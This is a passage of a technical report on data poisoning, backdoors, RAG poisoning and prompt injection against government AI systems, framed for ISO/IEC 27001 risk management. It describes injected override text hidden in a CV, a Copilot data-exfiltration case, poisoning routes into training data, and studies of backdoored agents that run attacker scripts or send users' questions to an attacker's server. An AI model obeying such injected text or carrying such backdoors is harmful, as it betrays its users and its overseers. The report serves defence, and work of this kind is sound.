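# Data poisoning and prompt injection in government AI systems, and how to manage them under ISO 27001

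## What the two attacks are and what an information security management system does

Data poisoning and prompt injection both attack an artificial intelligence (AI) system through the material it takes in. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters data that a model learns from or a system looks up, so that the outputs serve the attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Being able to edit a web page, fill in a form or send an email can be enough for either attack, and neither needs a stolen password or a flaw in the server software.

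A public agency can deal with both attacks within an information security management system (ISMS), which is the set of policies, roles and repeated risk processes an organisation uses to protect its information. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the international standard for an ISMS, ISO/IEC 27001.

### The kinds of AI system that agencies run

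US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and the lists give a fair picture of what governments do with it. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also counts more than 3,600, but at 41 agencies and with growth of 69%, so the total is more certain than the growth rate.

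For security purposes, most of these uses can be classed as predictive models, assistants or agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has divided its planned AI security guidance in nearly the same way, but it treats agents that work in groups as a separate case.

A predictive model takes in a record and returns a score or a category. Its developers usually train it on labeled past cases, such as claims marked honest or fraudulent. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The agency then runs the model on new cases. Brookings mentions one such federal system, which triages threats at FBI field offices.

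An assistant answers questions or drafts text. It is built on a large language model, a program that predicts which fragment of text, or token, should come next. A general model has no access to an agency's internal files, so many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document store and puts what it finds into the model's prompt, the text from which the model produces its answer. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lists common uses that include searching agency information with a retrieval system, sorting incoming email and summarising long reports. Agencies may report such a routine use once for many offices, so a count of individual use cases probably understates how common assistants are.

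An agent takes actions through tools. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses the reply to choose and run a function, and feeds the result into the next prompt. The function might send an email, change a record or run code. A mail assistant becomes an agent as soon as someone lets it send replies.

Agencies often rely on outside suppliers for these systems. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses whose origin agencies disclosed. An agency that relies on a supplier may never see the data used to train the model.

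### Where each attack enters

Data moves through an AI system in a fairly regular order, and most of the stages offer an attacker a way in.

| Stage | What it holds | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled past cases, or text from the web | Insert or change examples (data poisoning) |
| Model | The parameters that training produces, often a supplier's | Supply or alter a model so that it carries hidden behaviour |
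| Instructions | The operator's standing orders to a language model, or system prompt | Override them with text that enters further down |
| Retrieved documents | Files, emails and web pages that the system fetches | Plant false content (data poisoning) or commands (indirect prompt injection) |
| User input | The question, or the record to score | Type commands to a language model (direct prompt injection) |
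| Tool calls | The agent's actions, and the results that come back | Turn the actions to the attacker's ends, or plant commands in the results |

Poisoning can affect all three kinds of system, but prompt injection affects only assistants and agents, because a conventional predictive model has no system prompt and follows no written instructions. An assistant's software joins the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's question into a single text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this step, because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

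NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities are the most useful category for an agency, since most of them correspond to access that somebody holds. "Training data control" is the power to insert or modify training examples, which makes data poisoning possible. "Model control" is the power to change the model's parameters. "Resource control" is the power to change documents or web pages that the system will read while running, which indirect prompt injection requires. "Query access" is the ability to send the system inputs, as any visitor to a public chatbot can.

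Attackers' knowledge of a system ranges from "black-box", where they see little more than the public interface, to "white-box", where they know the system fully. In an adaptive attack, which is closer to white-box, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. Researchers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. If the attackers in a test knew nothing about the defence, a low rate is weak evidence that the defence would stop attackers who know about it.

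The taxonomy also gives each class of attack a code, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. An agency can copy these codes into its risk register, but with some care, because NIST's publication page for the taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index of codes begins.

The taxonomy's glossary defines data poisoning more narrowly than everyday usage does, limiting it to training data, and the main text covers poisoned document stores under indirect prompt injection. The wider definition, which counts poisoning of either as data poisoning, suits agencies better, because an agency that buys its model has little control over the training data but does control its own document store. Poisoned text contains false information, such as a wrong deadline for appeals, which an assistant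 may repeat while working as intended. An injection contains a command, such as one to hide the deadline, and can appear in the same file as poisoned text.

### An example of each, and two attacks that resemble them

Suppose a benefits agency retrains its fraud model every year on its own closed claims. A criminal group files several hundred small, genuine claims, each with the same odd phrase in a comments box, and staff correctly mark them as honest. The model may learn to treat the phrase as a sign of honesty. The group then puts the phrase on large false claims. Security researchers call planted behaviour a backdoor when it appears only if a chosen trigger, here the phrase, is present. The model scores all other claims as before, so ordinary accuracy checks can miss the problem. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature on predictive AI that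 need control of both the training data and the later inputs. Anyone who can file claims with this agency has some control over both.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system whose operator instructs a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never touches the system and only writes something that it later reads. The injection would be direct if the candidate typed the same words into the agency's chatbot. In the indirect case, the victim is often the system's own user, who has done nothing unusual.

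People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets round the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's output, for instance to obtain instructions for a crime. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, has complained about the confusion. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, makes the same mistake in the advice on using AI that it wrote with agencies from ten other countries. Its case study of prompt injection is the "Do Anything Now" prompt, a jailbreak with which users got ChatGPT to drop its safety restrictions. The techniques overlap, because wording that works as a jailbreak can also help an injected command succeed. Unlike a jailbreak, though, an injection can turn the system against the people it is supposed to serve. Testing a product for forbidden answers therefore gives an agency little assurance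 about commands hidden in its incoming post.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a finished model misreads it. It differs from poisoning because the training data and the model are unchanged, and from prompt injection because the input contains no command. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision system misidentified as speed limit signs. ASD's ACSC gives the example of someone speeding up a protected song slightly so that it passes an automatic copyright check while listeners still recognise it.

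### What the attacks put at risk

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means information stays correct and nobody changes it without authority. Availability means people can use information and systems when they need them. A risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 identifies possible losses of these three, so an agency has to be able to describe attacks on AI systems in the same terms. The NIST taxonomy makes this fairly easy because it sorts attacks by the same aims, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. For generative AI, it adds a fourth category, misuse, which includes jailbreaking.

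Poisoning is mainly a threat to integrity. The fraud model in the example still produces scores, but the attacker has determined the scores for some claims. An attacker who corrupts enough of the training data can also make a model useless to everyone, which is a loss of availability. Poisoning is less closely connected to confidentiality, though Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which poisoned data helped attackers infer general properties of a training set.

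Prompt injection can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) collects demonstrations against commercial products, many of which the vendors have since fixed. In one from February 2024, a phishing email carried an injection into Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Copilot retrieved sensitive information from the user's inbox and wrote it into a link in invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the information to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability that July. In a test on Google Docs, malicious content in a document compromised integrity by making the AI feature display a scam message that asked the reader to phone a number. The availability examples are milder. An instruction in an email made Copilot refuse to summarise that email, and a false entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory made ChatGPT refuse to give any further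 answers.

The harm an injection can cause depends on what the system can do. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with low privileges tricks it into using its high privileges on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. On that reasoning, a successful injection into an assistant that can only summarise text produces a bad summary, while the same injection into an agent that can change payment details may move money.

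### What an ISMS does

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixable in the way older software flaws are, and that some risk will remain after every precaution. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in modern cryptography, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. An agency that wants to use these systems therefore has to decide how much risk to accept and who is accountable for it.

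An ISMS is a way of making such decisions and revisiting them. ISO/IEC (2022), in the current edition of the standard, describes its purpose as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability through a risk management process, and giving interested parties confidence that the organisation manages its risks adequately. The requirements are generic and apply to an organisation of any type or size. They sit in clauses 4 to 10:

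- **Clause 4, context:** the organisation works out which circumstances and outside requirements matter, and draws the boundary of the ISMS. It has to consider where its own activities depend on those of other organisations, which brings in AI suppliers.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** top management sets the security policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning:** the organisation assesses its risks, chooses how to treat them and sets objectives.
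- **Clause 7, support:** it provides money, competent staff, training and documents.
- **Clause 8, operation:** it carries out the plans, including the risk assessments.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** it measures results, conducts internal audits and reports to management.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** it corrects failures and keeps improving the system.

Clause 6 is the most important clause for AI threats. Each risk needs an owner, who must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the organisation has applied its controls (the standard's term for safeguards). The organisation first determines which controls its risks require, then compares them with the 93 reference controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. It records its chosen controls in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including them and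 for leaving out any Annex A controls.

Annex A is thus a checklist rather than a technical specification. ISO/IEC states that the list is not exhaustive and that organisations may design their own controls or take them from any source. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, and the current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out on 25 October 2022, so there is little reason to expect the attack to appear in Annex A. Newer documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090, deal with AI directly. An agency can also add AI-specific safeguards to its existing ISMS without waiting for a new edition.

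Certification is a separate, optional step in which an outside body audits the ISMS against the standard. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move from the 2013 edition to the current one. An organisation that claims conformity may not exclude any requirement in clauses 4 to 10. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a working risk process exists within the stated boundary, but poor evidence about any particular AI product, because the organisation draws that boundary and sets its own criteria for accepting risk. An agency could leave a chatbot outside the ISMS, or formally accept the risk of prompt injection, and still hold a valid certificate.

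## How poisoned training data changes a model

Nobody reads all the text that goes into a large language model, and few agencies recheck every closed case before they retrain a fraud model. Training fits the model's parameters to whatever examples the data contains, so someone who can add examples can change the model without access to the developer's computers.

### The attacker's problem

The usual formal statement puts one optimisation problem inside another:

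- **The attacker** chooses poison P from a feasible set S so as to minimise A(θ(P)).
- **The developer**, by training, finds θ(P), the value of θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

D is the clean training data and P is the poisoned data, so the developer trains on the combined set D ∪ P. θ is the model's parameters. L is the training loss, a number that measures how badly a model with those parameters fits the data, and θ(P) is the set of parameters that training produces when the data includes P. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. S limits P to data the attacker can supply, such as up to 25 claims that staff will accept as genuine, or up to 250 web pages.

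The attacker controls only P. Finding the best P would take a full training run for every candidate. Researchers who test these attacks on language models therefore mostly write plausible poisoned examples, by hand or with another language model, and measure how well they work.

Poisoning attacks differ mainly in A, the quantity the attacker tries to minimize. If the attacker wants to make the model useless, A falls as errors on ordinary cases rise. In targeted misclassification, A depends only on certain cases, such as next year's claims from one address, and is low when the model gives those cases the wrong label the attacker chose. For a backdoor, A measures both whether the model misbehaves when the trigger is present and whether it performs normally when the trigger is absent, so that nobody looks for a problem.

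It takes a lot of poisoned data to damage a model's general performance. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training data was corrupt. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text, which measures how badly a model predicts that text. The poisoned model's relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

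Halder and colleagues also prove that the exponent a should equal 2 if the loss varies smoothly. Clean training leaves the parameters at a minimum of the loss. A small poisoned share ε shifts them by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of that distance. A tenth of the poison should therefore do a hundredth of the damage. In the real training runs, the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the square law predicts the damage to any particular model poorly. The damage still depended on the poisoned share, and even a small share of a web-sized dataset is a lot of text.

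### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency's fraud model gives each claim a single score. Among past cases, 100 honest claims have a mean score of 2, and the fraudulent claims have a mean of 8. The model sets its threshold at the midpoint, 5, and sends every claim that scores higher to an investigator.

An attacker now adds 25 claims to the training data, each with a score of 10 and the label "honest". The mean of the honest group rises to (100 × 2 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 3.6. The threshold, which is the midpoint between 3.6 and 8, rises from 5 to 5.8, so fraudulent claims scoring between 5 and 5.8 now pass. In the formal terms, D is the past cases, P is the 25 additions, θ is the threshold, and A falls as more fraud gets through.

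With m poisoned cases instead of 25, the threshold rises by 4m / (100 + m). Raising it to 7 would take 100 poisoned cases, as many as there are honest ones. If the agency had 10,000 honest cases on file, 25 poisoned cases would raise the threshold by only about 0.01. The higher threshold applies to everyone's claims, not only the attacker's, so an audit of claims that passed may show that fraud losses have gone up.

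### Why a backdoor needs less data

The odd phrase in the comments box from the earlier example affects the model differently, through a second input, t, which is 1 if a claim contains the phrase and 0 otherwise. The model subtracts w × t from the score before comparing the result with the threshold, and training finds the best value of w.

None of the clean cases contains the phrase, so t is 0 in all of them and only the poisoned cases affect w. If five claims score 10, contain the phrase and are labelled "honest", the best fit is w = 8, which lowers their scores to the honest average of 2. The threshold stays at 5 and claims without the phrase score the same as before, so ordinary accuracy checks miss the backdoor. If an attacker adds the phrase to a fraudulent claim that scores 10, its score drops to 2 and it passes.

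The effect of poisoning depends on how many training examples contain the trigger, regardless of their share of the data. Five poisoned cases would have the same effect among 10,000 honest cases as among 100.

Real neural networks are more complicated than this simple model because the same parameters affect many behaviours. Clean data can therefore interfere with a backdoor, and further clean training can weaken it. The simple model still predicts the pattern researchers have since found in language models.

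### The stages at which poison can enter

A fraud model usually has one round of training, while a language model has several. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of example requests and good answers. In feedback training, people or automatic checks grade the model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes highly graded answers more likely. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

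Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into pretraining data. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that few researchers have studied how practical this is. They cite earlier work by Wan and colleagues, in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human ratings that guide reinforcement learning, and so planted a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

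An agency that buys a finished model also gets any poisoning from the supplier's pretraining. If the agency then fine-tunes the model on its own case files, anyone who can write to those files can poison the model too. An attacker who can edit the document store an assistant draws on can influence its answers without poisoning any training data.

There is only weak evidence that users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, though it is often cited as the first famous case of this. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and in March 2016 it began posting racist messages. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. Users reportedly got some of the posts by asking Tay to repeat what they had written,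 which requires no learning. Tay composed other posts itself, and poisoning may explain those. Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets and suspended the experiment.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Until 2025, researchers generally described pretraining poison as a percentage of the data. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can poison up to 0.1% of the training set. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, that is hundreds of millions of poisoned tokens, and the attack would seem to become less practical as models grow.

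Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

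Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To measure success, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant visibly garbled text.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200. The effect was about the same across model sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

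Souly and colleagues then tested other behaviours and stages of training. They taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to one family of models.

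These results are good evidence that a larger dataset does not by itself dilute a backdoor, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents can compromise a commercial product. Producing gibberish and changing language are among the easiest behaviours to plant, and Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through, and they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German one.

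False content can also do harm without any trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation, Oermann and his team at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The false claims were in 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate.

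An increase of 4.8% is modest, but it affects people who ask ordinary questions. NYU Langone reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned models. This kind of poisoning should be easier to find than a backdoor, because asking enough questions about vaccines will reveal it, but testers must first think to ask about vaccines. The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign of safety. It also argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

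### Getting poison into a training set

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past a developer who chooses which data to collect.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to do this. The first exploits datasets whose publishers release only a list of web addresses, leaving each developer to download the content. Some of the listed domains expire. An attacker can buy one and put new content at the old address, and every developer who downloads the dataset afterwards receives it. The lists tend to stay unchanged for years, so the attacker has plenty of time.

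The second method is to time false edits to Wikipedia so that they enter the periodic snapshots developers often train on instead of the live site. The snapshot process goes through articles in a fixed, publicly documented order, and Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. Souly and colleagues quote an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set.

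Wikipedia is only a small part of what developers collect, however. It accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the set's successor, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked instead at the comment sections of ordinary websites, and estimated the chance that a comment survives each step on the way to a training set:

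| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| A page in a large public web crawl has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts plain text from the page | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All steps together | about 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to post comments on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Comparing this with the 250-document result understates the difficulty, because the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words and shared the page with other text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of the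 false claims, so misinformation may be easier to insert through comments than the backdoor that needed only 250 documents.

The researchers inserted comments into saved copies of web pages and tested automated posting on private WordPress installations. They posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming users. They used the filters of one open dataset, and the big commercial developers may filter differently.

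Researchers have therefore not demonstrated the full attack, from a stranger's post on a public page to a working backdoor in a commercial model. Some planted backdoors through pretraining, but only in models they had trained themselves. Others studied how an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set, but did not attack anyone's real training run. An agency should treat a poisoned foundation model as plausible, but poisoning of its own retraining data is a more immediate concern, because the attacker may only need to be able to file claims.

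### Whether backdoors survive later training

If safety training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned pretraining data would matter much less to a buyer. Several experiments indicate that it does not.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models into chat assistants. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The attack that makes a model produce gibberish still had an effect when only 0.001% was poisoned.

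In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models to study the effects of safety training. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into code when a trigger appeared. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), it stayed active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes made the problem worse. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some cases it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, so their results don't settle whether backdoors from poisoned web data would also survive safety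 training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a working agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the machine.

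Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table gives the attack success rate after all the clean training. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

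| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare punctuation as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger for a public body because the attacker needs no access to the target's systems once the model is in use, and a department's name would presumably work as well as a company's. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and they never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger.

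The style of the poisoned documents also made a large difference. These figures come from documents that state the rule in plain prose, such as a programmer's note that a certain path now triggers a certain command. When Hu and colleagues instead used mock conversations in which an assistant carries out the command, the success rate for the file path at the largest size fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that the prose gives the model a belief about what a situation calls for, which later training never contradicts, while the conversations teach a habit that later training overwrites.

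Smaller doses were much less effective. With the punctuation trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting the best of 32 attempts. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, 250, to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues trained only one model with 2,500 poisoned documents, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result suggests that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of behaviour.

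Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data with claims that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but by only 2.6 points after it. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones, whereas the backdoor of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with model size.

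One likely reason is that a backdoor's trigger never appears during clean fine-tuning, so the backdoor is never activated and corrected, much as the clean claims in the fraud example had no effect on w. A general preference shows up in ordinary conversation, where clean fine-tuning can correct it. If that is right, a supplier's fine-tuning offers some protection against planted opinions but little against backdoors. These models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so both trends could change at larger scale.

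Later training can strengthen a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, the open model Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The poisoned examples taught the models to forward a user's question to a server the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time, which few testers would notice. Lai and colleagues then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data.

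The attacker's server returned correct answers, so attempts that used it earned a higher reward than those that didn't, and reinforcement learning made them more common. Qwen3-8B sent no questions to the server for the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it was sending nearly all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually sent about 98%. After training, Qwen3-8B forwarded about 20% of unfamiliar questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 13%. In a version with a trigger, Claude Haiku 4.5 forwarded about 73% of unfamiliar questions that contained the trigger and about 7% of the others. In a government assistant, each forwarded question could contain personal data.

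The attack works only if the training environment allows connections to the internet and the attacker's server stays reachable throughout. The initial poisoning during fine-tuning also has to be strong enough. When poisoned examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning did not amplify the untriggered version of the attack.

Lai and colleagues also had the server add an instruction to recommend a certain brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B then mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers about printers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, which Lai and colleagues attribute to its safety training, but it still sent users' questions to the attacker.

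## How planted documents corrupt search, retrieval and memory

Most agencies buy a language model and connect it to their own documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who gets a document into that collection can change the model's answers as soon as the system indexes it. The UK government's *AI Insights* (2026) lists this attack as "RAG poisoning" and warns that internal systems, as well as public chatbots, are vulnerable.

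### How a system finds its documents

Retrieval has two phases. The system prepares documents when someone adds them to the store, and searches them when a user asks a question.

1. **Splitting.** The software cuts each document into chunks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, used chunks of 128 tokens, about the length of a paragraph.
2. **Turning text into vectors.** An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
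3. **Ranking.** The software converts the user's question into a vector too and scores every chunk by its similarity to the question. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, q·t / (|q||t|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. **Filling the prompt.** The software copies the k highest-scoring chunks, often three to five, into the prompt with the question. The model writes its answer from them.

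The similarity score does not depend on whether a chunk is true or who wrote it. Suppose a benefits assistant retrieves three chunks, and the best genuine matches for "How long do I have to appeal?" score 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74. A planted chunk that scores 0.85 enters the prompt and pushes out the one at 0.74. Three planted chunks scoring above 0.81 push out every genuine one. The number of lower-scoring chunks in the store makes no difference, so a large store gives little protection.

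### The two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. Under the retrieval condition, it must score high enough to be among the k chunks in the prompt. Under the generation condition, it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. In symbols, the attacker has a question Q and a false answer R, and adds a set of texts Γ to the store D so that

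LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R,

where E(Q; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k chunks that the search returns.

Zou and colleagues build each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. A language model writes a false passage of about 30 words that supports R. The attacker then puts other text in front of it to raise the similarity score. Because any text is most similar to itself, an attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model can use the question as that added text.

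On one set of questions, the attack worked best when the planted text contained both the question and the false passage, which together produced the false answer in 97% of cases. The false passage alone succeeded in 69%. The question alone succeeded in only 3%, although it got the text into the prompt every time.

The main experiment planted five texts for each of 100 questions in three public stores. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model:

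| Store | Genuine texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% |

### Why the attack is harder in practice

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model saw almost only planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts in the prompt outnumber those with the correct answer.

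Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on HotpotQA with a different answering model and one planted passage per question. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses. The usual scoring method counts all 60 as successes, even if a response mentions the false answer only to reject it. Another language model, used to judge the responses, classed only 35 as endorsing the false answer and gave no clear verdict on 9. Zou and colleagues had checked their scoring by hand and found it reliable, probably because their prompts contained little genuine text that could contradict the false answer.

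Splitting documents into chunks and rephrasing questions also weaken the attack. A chunk boundary may fall in the middle of the planted passage, and real users rarely word a question as the attacker expected. In the tests by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, rephrasing the question cut the success of earlier attacks by a further 40–50%.

Better attacks recover much of this loss. The same researchers trained a small language model to write planted texts that still work when the software cuts them in two or the user rephrases the question. With one text of about 31 words per question, their success rate was 88% on questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for the next best method. Rephrasing reduced their success rate by only 7%. Attackers also don't need to copy the question into the text. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts in *Ranking Is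 Not Deciding* (2026), the search still returned 93% of them.

The contents of the store matter too. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested a stealthier attack that uses a pair of documents. Both must appear in the top five results for the target question and stay out of the results for most ordinary questions. In a store of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum, the search returned both documents in 19 of 50 attempts, but only 3 attempts also met the stealth requirement. Combining vector search with keyword search reduced the 19 to zero. When attackers wrote their documents for both kinds of search, the combined search returned both in 20–44% of attempts.

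Thornton also tried the attack on a more realistic store of 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Planted documents written for other stores failed completely. Those written with the vendor's own embedding model always ranked first or second, though the test covered only three scenarios. An insider or contractor is more likely than a stranger to know which model an agency uses.

An agency should therefore treat success rates above 90% as possible but not typical. The risk is highest for questions that only one or two genuine documents answer, because a few planted texts can then outnumber them in the prompt.

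### Planted falsehoods and planted commands

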